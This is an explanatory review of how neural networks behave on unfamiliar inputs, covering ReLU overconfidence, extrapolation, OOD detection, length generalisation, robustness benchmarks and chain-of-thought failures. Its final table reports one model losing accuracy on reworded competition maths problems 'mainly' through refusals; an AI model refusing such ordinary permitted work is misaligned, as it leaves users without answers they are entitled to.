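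As long as no ReLU switches between outputting zero and passing on its input, each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$. When a ReLU switches, $V$ and $a$ change. For example, the network $f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ outputs 0 for negative inputs, rises with a slope of 1 until $x=1$, and falls with a slope of −1 after that, reaching −998 at $x=1{,}000$.

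A network with finitely many units has finitely many on-off patterns, so its inputs fall into finitely many regions, with one linear function in each. The regions are convex, meaning that each contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a ray from the origin cannot return to a region it has left. The ray therefore eventually stays in one region, where the output changes at a constant rate along it.

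A classifier can therefore become more confident as inputs move away from its training data. It turns its scores $f_k(x)$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides $e^{f_k(x)}$ for class $k$ by the sum of these terms over all classes. If there are two classes and their scores differ by $0.5x$, the classifier's confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.5x})$, which is 73% at $x=2$, 99.3% at $x=10$ and over 99.99% at $x=20$. If all the training inputs lay between −2 and 2, the data don't support the last two figures.

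Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that nearly all ReLU classifiers behave like this. For almost any input $x$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a scaling factor $\alpha$ and a class $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}\ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

and the confidence approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same slopes within a region, which a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. In the last region along the ray, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $v_k$ is its row of $V$. The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ gains a lead that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the constants eventually stop mattering. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number, a common remedy for overconfidence,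 only delays this. If that number is 10, the example above reaches the same confidence at $x=200$ instead of 20.

Other architectures can avoid the problem. A radial basis function network adds up bumps centred on the training examples, and every bump fades to zero with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that, far from the data, such a network gives each of $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$.

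Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. On each of four data sets, more than 98% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

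### Which functions a network extrapolates correctly

The argument from regions shows only that the output eventually becomes linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon this happens in networks that predict numbers. For a two-layer ReLU network in the infinite-width limit where features stay fixed, they proved that the difference between the slope at distance $t$ along a ray and its final value shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line always accounted for more than 99% of the output's variation, starting just outside the training range.

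Such a network can be accurate far from its training data only if the true function is also close to linear along each ray from the origin. Suppose a network has learned $x^2$ between −1 and 1 and continues past 1 with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2. At $x=10$ it predicts 19, but the correct value is 100. Xu and colleagues found large errors for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, their networks did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which bends at zero but is straight along every ray.

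Whether a network extrapolates a linear function correctly depends on its training data. If all the training inputs are positive, $y=x$ and $y=|x|$ fit them equally well, and a ReLU network can represent both. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network converges to the correct linear function if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. When they fixed one input at a constant value or kept some inputs on one side of zero, the errors outside the data were much larger. They connect this to spurious features, since a dataset in which camels appear only in deserts is missing some directions.

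Engineers can also build the nonlinear part of a task into the network. The usual algorithm for finding shortest paths in a graph repeatedly adds edge lengths and takes a minimum. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the learned part only has to add, which is linear. Xu and colleagues used this approach for graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph, and obtained good predictions on graphs of unfamiliar sizes. The approach works only when someone knows enough about the task to choose the right operation.

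### Drift towards a constant

These results suggest that networks should be wildly confident on unfamiliar inputs, but often they are not. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs on unfamiliar images and text often move towards one constant, the best answer for a network that has to ignore its input:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{c}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(c,y_i).$$

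For the cross-entropy loss, this constant gives each class its share of the training labels. For squared error, it is the average label.

They tested the idea on eight data sets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin lesions from patients in different countries and Amazon reviews by new users. They measured how far each test set was from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart, with scores ranging from 0.5 if it could not to 1 if it always could. The outputs were generally closer to the constant when the score was higher. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and a transformer.

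Some networks predicted a variance along with each answer, and that variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not just shrinking to zero. The variance should rise if the output is approaching the best constant. The evidence from Amazon reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model got wrong. Models are often less confident about their mistakes, so this selection may account for some of the drift.

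This happens because a trained layer responds strongly to features that point in the few directions that were useful in training. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that point partly in other directions, so less of their signal gets through, and it weakens further at each layer. The remaining signal comes mostly from the bias terms, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant.

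For example, suppose 80% of the training labels are class A and 20% are class B, and the network's final score for A (its log-odds) is a signal plus a bias of $\ln 4\approx1.39$. With a signal of −5, the network gives A a probability of 3%. If the input is unfamiliar and each of three layers passes on half as much signal as usual, the signal shrinks to −0.625 and the probability of A rises to 68%. With no signal, the probability is 80%, which is A's share of the training labels.

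Kang and colleagues support this with a theorem about deep ReLU networks without bias terms. Gradient descent with very small steps pushes the weights of such networks towards matrices that respond almost only to a single direction, so features outside that direction nearly vanish. Kang and colleagues also analysed a network with one bias term in the last layer. This bias term depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it matches the best constant only if those examples have a typical mix of labels.

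Outputs do not always drift towards the constant. Adversarial changes to MNIST digits made the features larger and moved the outputs away from the constant. A network's estimates of people's ages drifted towards the constant on blurred photographs but rose when isolated pixels were corrupted. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles.

### Two kinds of distance

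The findings are compatible because they concern different ways of leaving the data.

| Work | How inputs leave the data | Networks and loss | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | Scaled up without limit | ReLU classifiers with softmax, whatever the loss | Confidence approaches 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | Further along a ray, starting just outside the data | ReLU networks trained with squared error | It follows a straight line |
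| Kang and colleagues | Unfamiliar content at an ordinary scale | Deep image and text networks, three losses | It usually moves towards the best constant |

Multiplying an input by a large number also multiplies its signal, until the bias terms are negligible. Changing the input's content without changing its scale tends to weaken the signal, so the bias terms matter more. The same ReLU network can show both effects. Many transformers rescale their features to a standard size in every layer, so Hein and colleagues' theorem does not apply to them.

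Hein and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test images and between 74% and 80% on four other collections of photographs. Confidence fell, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but stayed far above the 10% that the best constant prediction gives each class. Average confidence was 100% on noise images altered to raise it.

Drift towards a constant prediction makes a system cautious only if that constant is a cautious answer. Only 1.2% of the NIH chest X-rays had a pneumonia label, so the best constant prediction for a network trained on them is a 98.8% probability of no pneumonia. If the network's output drifted towards that value on a scan unlike those it was trained on, it would look like a confident prediction of no pneumonia.

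Kang and colleagues showed that the choice of loss can help. In their task, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 80%. They trained one network to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ points on average, so the best constant prediction favours declining. This network declined more often as inputs moved further from the training data, while an ordinary classifier that named its most likely class almost never declined. The two earned similar scores on familiar data, but the first network's advantage grew with the shift.

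### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector tries to flag unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the answer. The simplest method uses the network's highest class probability,

$$s(x)=\max_c\,p(c\mid x),$$

and flags the input if $s(x)$ is below a threshold. Another common method measures how far the input's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how much features normally vary in each direction. This measure is the Mahalanobis distance.

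Researchers score detectors by AUC, here the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher $s(x)$ than a random OOD input. They also set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs and measure the fraction of OOD inputs it accepts. When Hein and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, the AUC was 0.850, but the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Average confidence can be lower on OOD inputs while most of them still score above the threshold.

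Training the network to give low confidence on noise images helped in this case. With a version that also searched near each noise image for the noise that produced the highest confidence, confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 did not rise. Confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas cannot fix such failures. Low confidence means that the network doesn't clearly favour one class, and a large feature distance means that the input's features are unusual, but neither is the same as the input coming from another distribution. A photograph of two familiar objects can produce low confidence, and an unknown object can share the features that separate the known classes. In their experiment,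 a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks didn't need to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUC of only 0.537.

Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors based on class scores accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, which a real detector could not do. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet images, its AUC on a hard test was below 0.95. They call the gap from a perfect AUC of 1 irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might separate the images better using the same features.

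Showing a network examples of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs during training helps it detect similar ones later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other" but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about a broad collection of outside images mostly improved detection, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than ten percentage points. Such a drop would matter to a hospital, for example, which would usually prefer a correct diagnosis on scans from a new machine to a warning that the machine is new.

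Theory gives similar reasons for pessimism. If some OOD inputs look exactly like in-distribution ones, no rule can separate them. Even without such overlap, the learner must detect OOD inputs of any kind after seeing only in-distribution examples. For one family of problems, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detection is learnable only if the learner can choose from every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by letting the number of examples needed vary with the problem, instead of requiring one number that works for all problems.

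A detector can also score poorly because the benchmark is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "OOD" images included a class that the model had been trained on. The AUC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 after the class was removed. Correcting this flaw does not resolve Li and colleagues' objection.

### Longer sequences

An input can be unfamiliar to a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, just because it is long. If training strings have at most 50 symbols, a string of 100 lies outside the training support. Models sometimes handle longer strings correctly anyway, which researchers call length generalisation. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed on 20-digit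 ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalise to 60 digits.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to predict which tasks transformers will still do correctly on inputs longer than those they were trained on. They use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions where some condition holds and compare the counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the totals, and the same few lines work at any length. Programs may also look at nearby positions or use repeating position patterns, such as odd and even.

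Their theorem concerns an idealised learner that is given the right answers for all strings up to length $n/2$ and picks nearly the simplest transformer that reproduces them. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for large enough $n$ the chosen transformer gives the right answers for all strings up to length $n$. This is because only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates, and each wrong one fails at some length, so it is ruled out once the training strings reach that length. The theorem gives no bound on how large $n$ must be.

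Some tasks, such as copying arbitrary text, have no C-RASP program. A C-RASP program can carry information from the first half of a string to the second only in a summary whose size grows with the logarithm of the string's length. When the length goes from a thousand symbols to a million, the summary doubles in size, but copying requires a thousand times as much information. Adding long numbers is impossible in C-RASP for a similar reason.

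Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150, counting a string as correct only if every step was right. They used 17 sets of strings that simple automata can recognise. The transformers succeeded on the 13 sets for which the researchers found C-RASP programs and failed on the four for which they proved that none exists. One of those four looks trivial, as it consists of the strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. Copying also matched the theory, as it was easy for strings without repeated symbols and hard for strings with them. The researchers chose training settings by performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the result shows what transformers can do with some tuning on strings longer than those they trained on. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP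 the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know of.

An engineer can know that a model will generalize to longer strings once its training strings are long enough, without knowing how long they must be. Yang and colleagues proved that for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program to be learned. For transformers that round all numbers to a fixed precision, as real computers do, a length that grows exponentially with program size is sufficient, and some programs need strings that long.

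Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, take the number of training strings into account too. For $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols from an alphabet of $s$, they bound the error at length $K$ and all greater lengths by

$$\frac{\rho B}{N\,a(K)},\qquad a(K)=\Pr\big[\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ trials}\big],$$

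where each trial succeeds with probability $1/s$ and $\rho=s/(s-1)$. $B$ depends on the sizes of the networks and the required confidence. $C$ limits how many stages a string can pass through before it either exposes a difference between the learned rule and the right one or never will.

With two symbols and $C=10$, $a(K)$ is about 0.001 for strings of 10 symbols and 0.59 for strings of 20, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again, to 40, brings $a(K)$ close to 1 but cuts the number of strings by less than half, so the total amount of text increases.

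Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary training on three kinds of task. In one, the model had to report whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared yet. A random string takes about 50 letters on average to include them all, so a model trained on short strings almost never sees a case where they have all appeared. For a given amount of training text, models trained on fewer, longer strings generally did best on strings five times as long as those in training. The analysis included only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. The pattern matches the theory, but Henry and colleagues say the constants in the bound are too large to give realistic numerical guarantees.

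*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that it is still hard to make models work reliably on sequences much longer than those in training, even with carefully tuned position markers. Its Sudoku solver avoids the problem by working in segments about as long as those in training and summarising as it goes, so the total reasoning can become many times longer without lengthening the segments.

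## Measured accuracy on shifted images and reworded problems

Researchers can also test robustness empirically by scoring many trained models on the same two test sets, one of new data from the training distribution and one of shifted data. For image classifiers, accuracy on the first set often closely predicts accuracy on the second, which is usually lower.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules and random forests to large convolutional networks. They plotted each model as a point, with its in-distribution accuracy $A_P$ on one axis and its OOD accuracy $A_Q$ on the other. They stretched both axes with the function $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $z$. On these axes, most of the points lay close to a straight line:

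$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P)+b.$$

The last column of the table is $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | What changes in testing | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
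| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn household objects | Lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a model for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the model's size moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one, but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks.

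The line is usually below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy under the shift. For example, ImageNet models typically lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set. If the line has a slope of 1 and a model on it falls from 75% to 63%, a model with 85% on ImageNet would get about 76% on ImageNet-V2. The second model loses only 9 points, but it is no more robust than the line predicts for a model of its accuracy.

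Bounds such as Ben-David and colleagues' allow far more variation than the linear trend between in-distribution and OOD accuracy does. If two distributions differ by 0.2 in the relevant sense, a model with 90% accuracy on one could have anywhere from 70% to 100% on the other. The linear trend predicts OOD accuracy much more precisely, but it is unproven, and fitting it requires testing several models on labelled OOD data.

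Miller and colleagues suggest a partial explanation based on Gaussian data. Suppose an input with label +1 or −1 is that label times a fixed vector $\mu$, plus Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has accuracy

$$A_P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

If the shift multiplies all the noise by $\gamma$, the fraction is divided by $\gamma$ for every classifier, so the points lie exactly on a line with slope $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma=1.25$, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 85%. If the shift adds noise in only some directions, the fraction shrinks by different factors for classifiers that rely on different directions, and the points no longer lie on one line. This agrees with one of the exceptions Miller and colleagues found, where adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images weakened the correlation.

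Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test whether models can detect tumour, is a more worrying exception. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, though strongly altering the training images reduced it. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data and irrelevant features can even make the line slope downwards, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on shifted data.

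Even when the line fits closely over a wide range of accuracies, models with similar accuracy before a shift can differ after it. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks were almost identical in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images but varied by several percentage points on pixelated ones. The line would have predicted nearly the same result for all of them. It is a good guide to whether a 90% model will beat a 70% model after a shift, but a poor one for choosing between two 90% models.

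### Effective robustness

Since a better model usually does better on shifted data too, comparing raw OOD accuracies mixes general accuracy with robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness, using a collection of 204 models. If $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models, then a model $f$ has effective robustness

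$$\rho(f)=A_Q(f)-\beta\big(A_P(f)\big).$$

In the example above, $\beta(75\%)$ is 63%. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2 would have an effective robustness of 6 points.

Effective robustness can be misleading by itself. If random guesses among 1,000 classes replace half of the ordinary model's answers, its accuracy falls from 75% to about 37.5% on ImageNet and from 63% to about 31.5% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts 25.5% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of 6 points. The 2020 paper therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. In this example it is about −31 points. A useful method needs positive values of both, and few models at the time had them.

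### Why CLIP departed from the line

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first well-known exception. It learned from 400 million images and their captions, mostly without the fixed categories that ordinary classifiers use. It was trained to match each image to its own caption rather than to other images' captions. To classify a photograph, it compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It lost about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, half the usual amount, and lost less than earlier models on many other shifts.

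CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. Training set size was already an unlikely cause, because earlier work had found that training on random subsets of a data set lowers accuracy without moving a model off the line that relates accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on shifted images.

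To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images and their text using CLIP's training method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting training with the text half of OpenAI's CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

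They also tried the reverse, keeping varied web images and removing nearly all the language. They used about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP-style training was known to give extra robustness. A network first learned from the images alone, then learned ImageNet's categories from the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one category name.

| Training on the same Flickr collection | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
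|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then category names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model was about as robust as the first for its accuracy. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the wording of the test phrases as the source of CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred variations they tested, new wording raised effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy, as random guessing would. CLIP's training objective did not explain the robustness either, because models trained on ImageNet with similar objectives stayed close to the ordinary line.

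This is good evidence that the variety of the images was the main cause. Language helped indirectly, because captions let researchers train on varied images that nobody has sorted into categories. However, the experiments used much weaker models than OpenAI's and did not identify which kinds of variety matter. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

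CLIP's success also made ImageNet accuracy a worse guide to accuracy on other datasets. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, compared 36 models trained on class labels with 39 image-text models. Many of the image-text models did better on shifted images despite similar or lower ImageNet scores, so no single line relating the two accuracies fitted both groups.

A measure of how bad the mistakes were worked better. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges ImageNet's categories in a tree. For a true category $y$ and a wrong answer $y'$, Shi and colleagues computed

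$$D(y',y)=g(y)-g\big(N(y,y')\big),$$

where $N(y,y')$ is the lowest point in the tree that lies above both categories and $g$ measures how specific a point is. Calling a cat a dog gives a small distance, and calling it a car gives a large one. The average distance over a model's mistakes on ImageNet correlated strongly with its accuracy on five shifted sets, for both groups of models.

They suggest that a model that recognises an ostrich by its neck and legs will sometimes call it a crane, while one that relies on the grass in the image may call it a lion. This is plausible, but the correlation alone does not establish it. The measure is useful only when the categories form a sensible hierarchy.

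### When the test images are no longer new

If varied training data caused CLIP's robustness, the data may have taught the network features that work in new situations, or they may have included situations that were new to earlier networks. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web collections already contain sketches, blurred photographs and images damaged by compression. Test sets made of such images are OOD for a network trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on the web.

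They therefore made six kinds of distortion that should be very rare online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers cut from other photographs. They applied these at five strengths to images in 16 broad categories, then tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The new images separated models that had looked similar on older shifted sets. In one comparison of nine web-trained models, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on the older sets.

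To check that the pictures still contained enough information, Li and colleagues trained a large web-trained model further on examples of the exact distortions.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
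| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Guessing would give about 6% accuracy, so the model carried over much of its ability to unfamiliar distortions. Training on those distortions directly added another 30 points on average, so both readings of CLIP's success are partly right.

The best models also did as well as the best people on three of the distortions and much better on the other three, although people beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on such tests. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. Models and people tended to get different pictures wrong. On a scale where 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more agreement than chance, their consistency ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use clues such as the background,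 which could fail in other settings.

The older test sets are still difficult for smaller models in measurements from 2026. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) lists a mid-sized CLIP model's accuracy as 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.9% on ImageNet-V2, 46.1% on sketches and 47.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong. RLCF, a method that adapts the model during testing, raises the model's average accuracy over four shifted sets from 57.2% to 69.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A to 71.2%.

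Better results on one shift can come with worse results on another. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 image-text models, including versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial changes to pixels. These versions averaged 34.2% accuracy on natural photographs from ImageNet-A, worse than ordinary CLIP. They averaged only 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading written labels, such as a cat with a sign that reads "dog". SigLIP2, a newer family of models, did best in nearly every test.

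Ordinary CLIP averaged 38.3% accuracy on generated pictures of ten kinds of animal, where guessing gives 10%. Jia and colleagues had searched for scene descriptions that would produce misleading pictures, so this figure is better evidence of how bad CLIP's failures can be than of how often they occur.

### Does success on one shift predict success on another?

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked this about language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They trained existing models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used 32 to 128 training examples from one data set and tested the models on seven others. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from SNLI, a data set based on descriptions of photographs. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

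| Test set | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Both models appear to generalise well if tested only on MNLI, but OPT appears to have learned nothing useful if tested only on PAWS, which pairs sentences with similar words and sometimes different meanings.

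Scores on two shifted test sets often rise together during training because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each shifted-set score from the in-distribution score at the same point in training and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. For example, a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy might usually score 70% on one shifted set and 60% on another. If it scores 74% and 57% instead, the differences are +4 and −3 percentage points. They then measured how the differences for the two sets correlated over training.

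The correlations between test sets followed no consistent pattern. The same two sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not have stronger correlations. The study covers a single task, and the models may have seen some of the test sets before. Still, its results are a good reason to doubt any claim of general robustness based on one shifted set.

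Related methods try to predict OOD accuracy from unlabelled test inputs, for example by measuring how often separately trained models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that such methods fail when the test groups break a strong spurious correlation. When the groups were just different categories of object, the predicted and actual rankings of models agreed fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The predictions are therefore least reliable when a network has learned a shortcut, which is when a warning would be most useful.

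### Step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

Language models often answer hard questions by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that these steps imitate patterns in the training data and fail when a problem doesn't fit those patterns. Outsiders don't know exactly what data companies used to train their large models, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own models from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, on an artificial task.

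Each problem starts with a short string of letters and two operations to apply in order. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model has to write the result of the first operation and then the final answer.

The models were right on every problem of a kind they had trained on. The table shows what happened with new combinations.

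| Combinations in training | Combination in testing | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models did the first operation correctly and then applied the wrong second one. In a similar example, a model trained only on rotate–shift was told to rotate the string HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted this to HFCU instead of rotating it back to HUSP. In the third row, the models carried out the operations in the order they had trained on. Their answers were right only because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. Accuracy was zero in the same kind of test with a third operation for which the order mattered.

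Changing the length of the strings reduced accuracy just as much. Models trained on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters completely right, and often produced four-letter answers anyway. Random changes to the wording also reduced accuracy, and more changes reduced it further. But the models recovered quickly after further training, even when only 0.015% of the examples were of the new kind.

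Zhao and colleagues also tested models on operations that never appeared in training, and accuracy was again zero. No learner could have done better, because nothing in the data indicated what the new symbol meant. The first two rows of the table are much stronger evidence. In those tests, the models had seen each operation in both positions, and a person who had learned the two operations separately could easily have repeated one.

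Zhao and colleagues also give a bound on the test error,

$$R_Q(f)\le\hat R_S(f)+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any event. The bound adds little to the experiments. Its last term applies Hoeffding's inequality to the training error, which is not valid for a trained network. If all training strings have four letters and all test strings have five, $\Delta$ is 1, and the bound is larger than the worst possible loss. It is then compatible with complete success as well as complete failure.

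Tiny models trained on letter puzzles may not represent large ones trained on much of the internet, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests with two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after training them further on the puzzles. Both solved every familiar problem. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. When trained on two-step problems, both scored almost zero on one-step and three-step problems.

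This answers only part of the objection. The two models trained on about 3 million puzzle examples (24,000 steps of 128), and that much practice on a narrow task could make even a capable model follow a fixed routine. The puzzles also used symbols for the operations. A fairer test of a large model's general ability would explain an unfamiliar operation in plain words and ask the model to carry it out without extra training.

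### Reworded mathematics problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems or added irrelevant details. Even the best models of the time lost accuracy, which gave critics some support because it suggested that the models were partly matching familiar wording. Those models are now old. Newer ones solve nearly all of the original problems, so researchers have moved to harder problems and more unusual changes.

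In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, using 13 reversible rules that left the numbers, the logic and the answer unchanged. Some rules reverse the order of the words or insert "not not" before adjectives. Others alternate the letters of two problems, so that "cat" and "dog" become "cdaotg", or write the text into a grid to be read up and down the columns. For every rule except "not not", they explained the rule or the substitutions to the model and told it to recover the original problem before solving it.

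| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52%, mainly refusals |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

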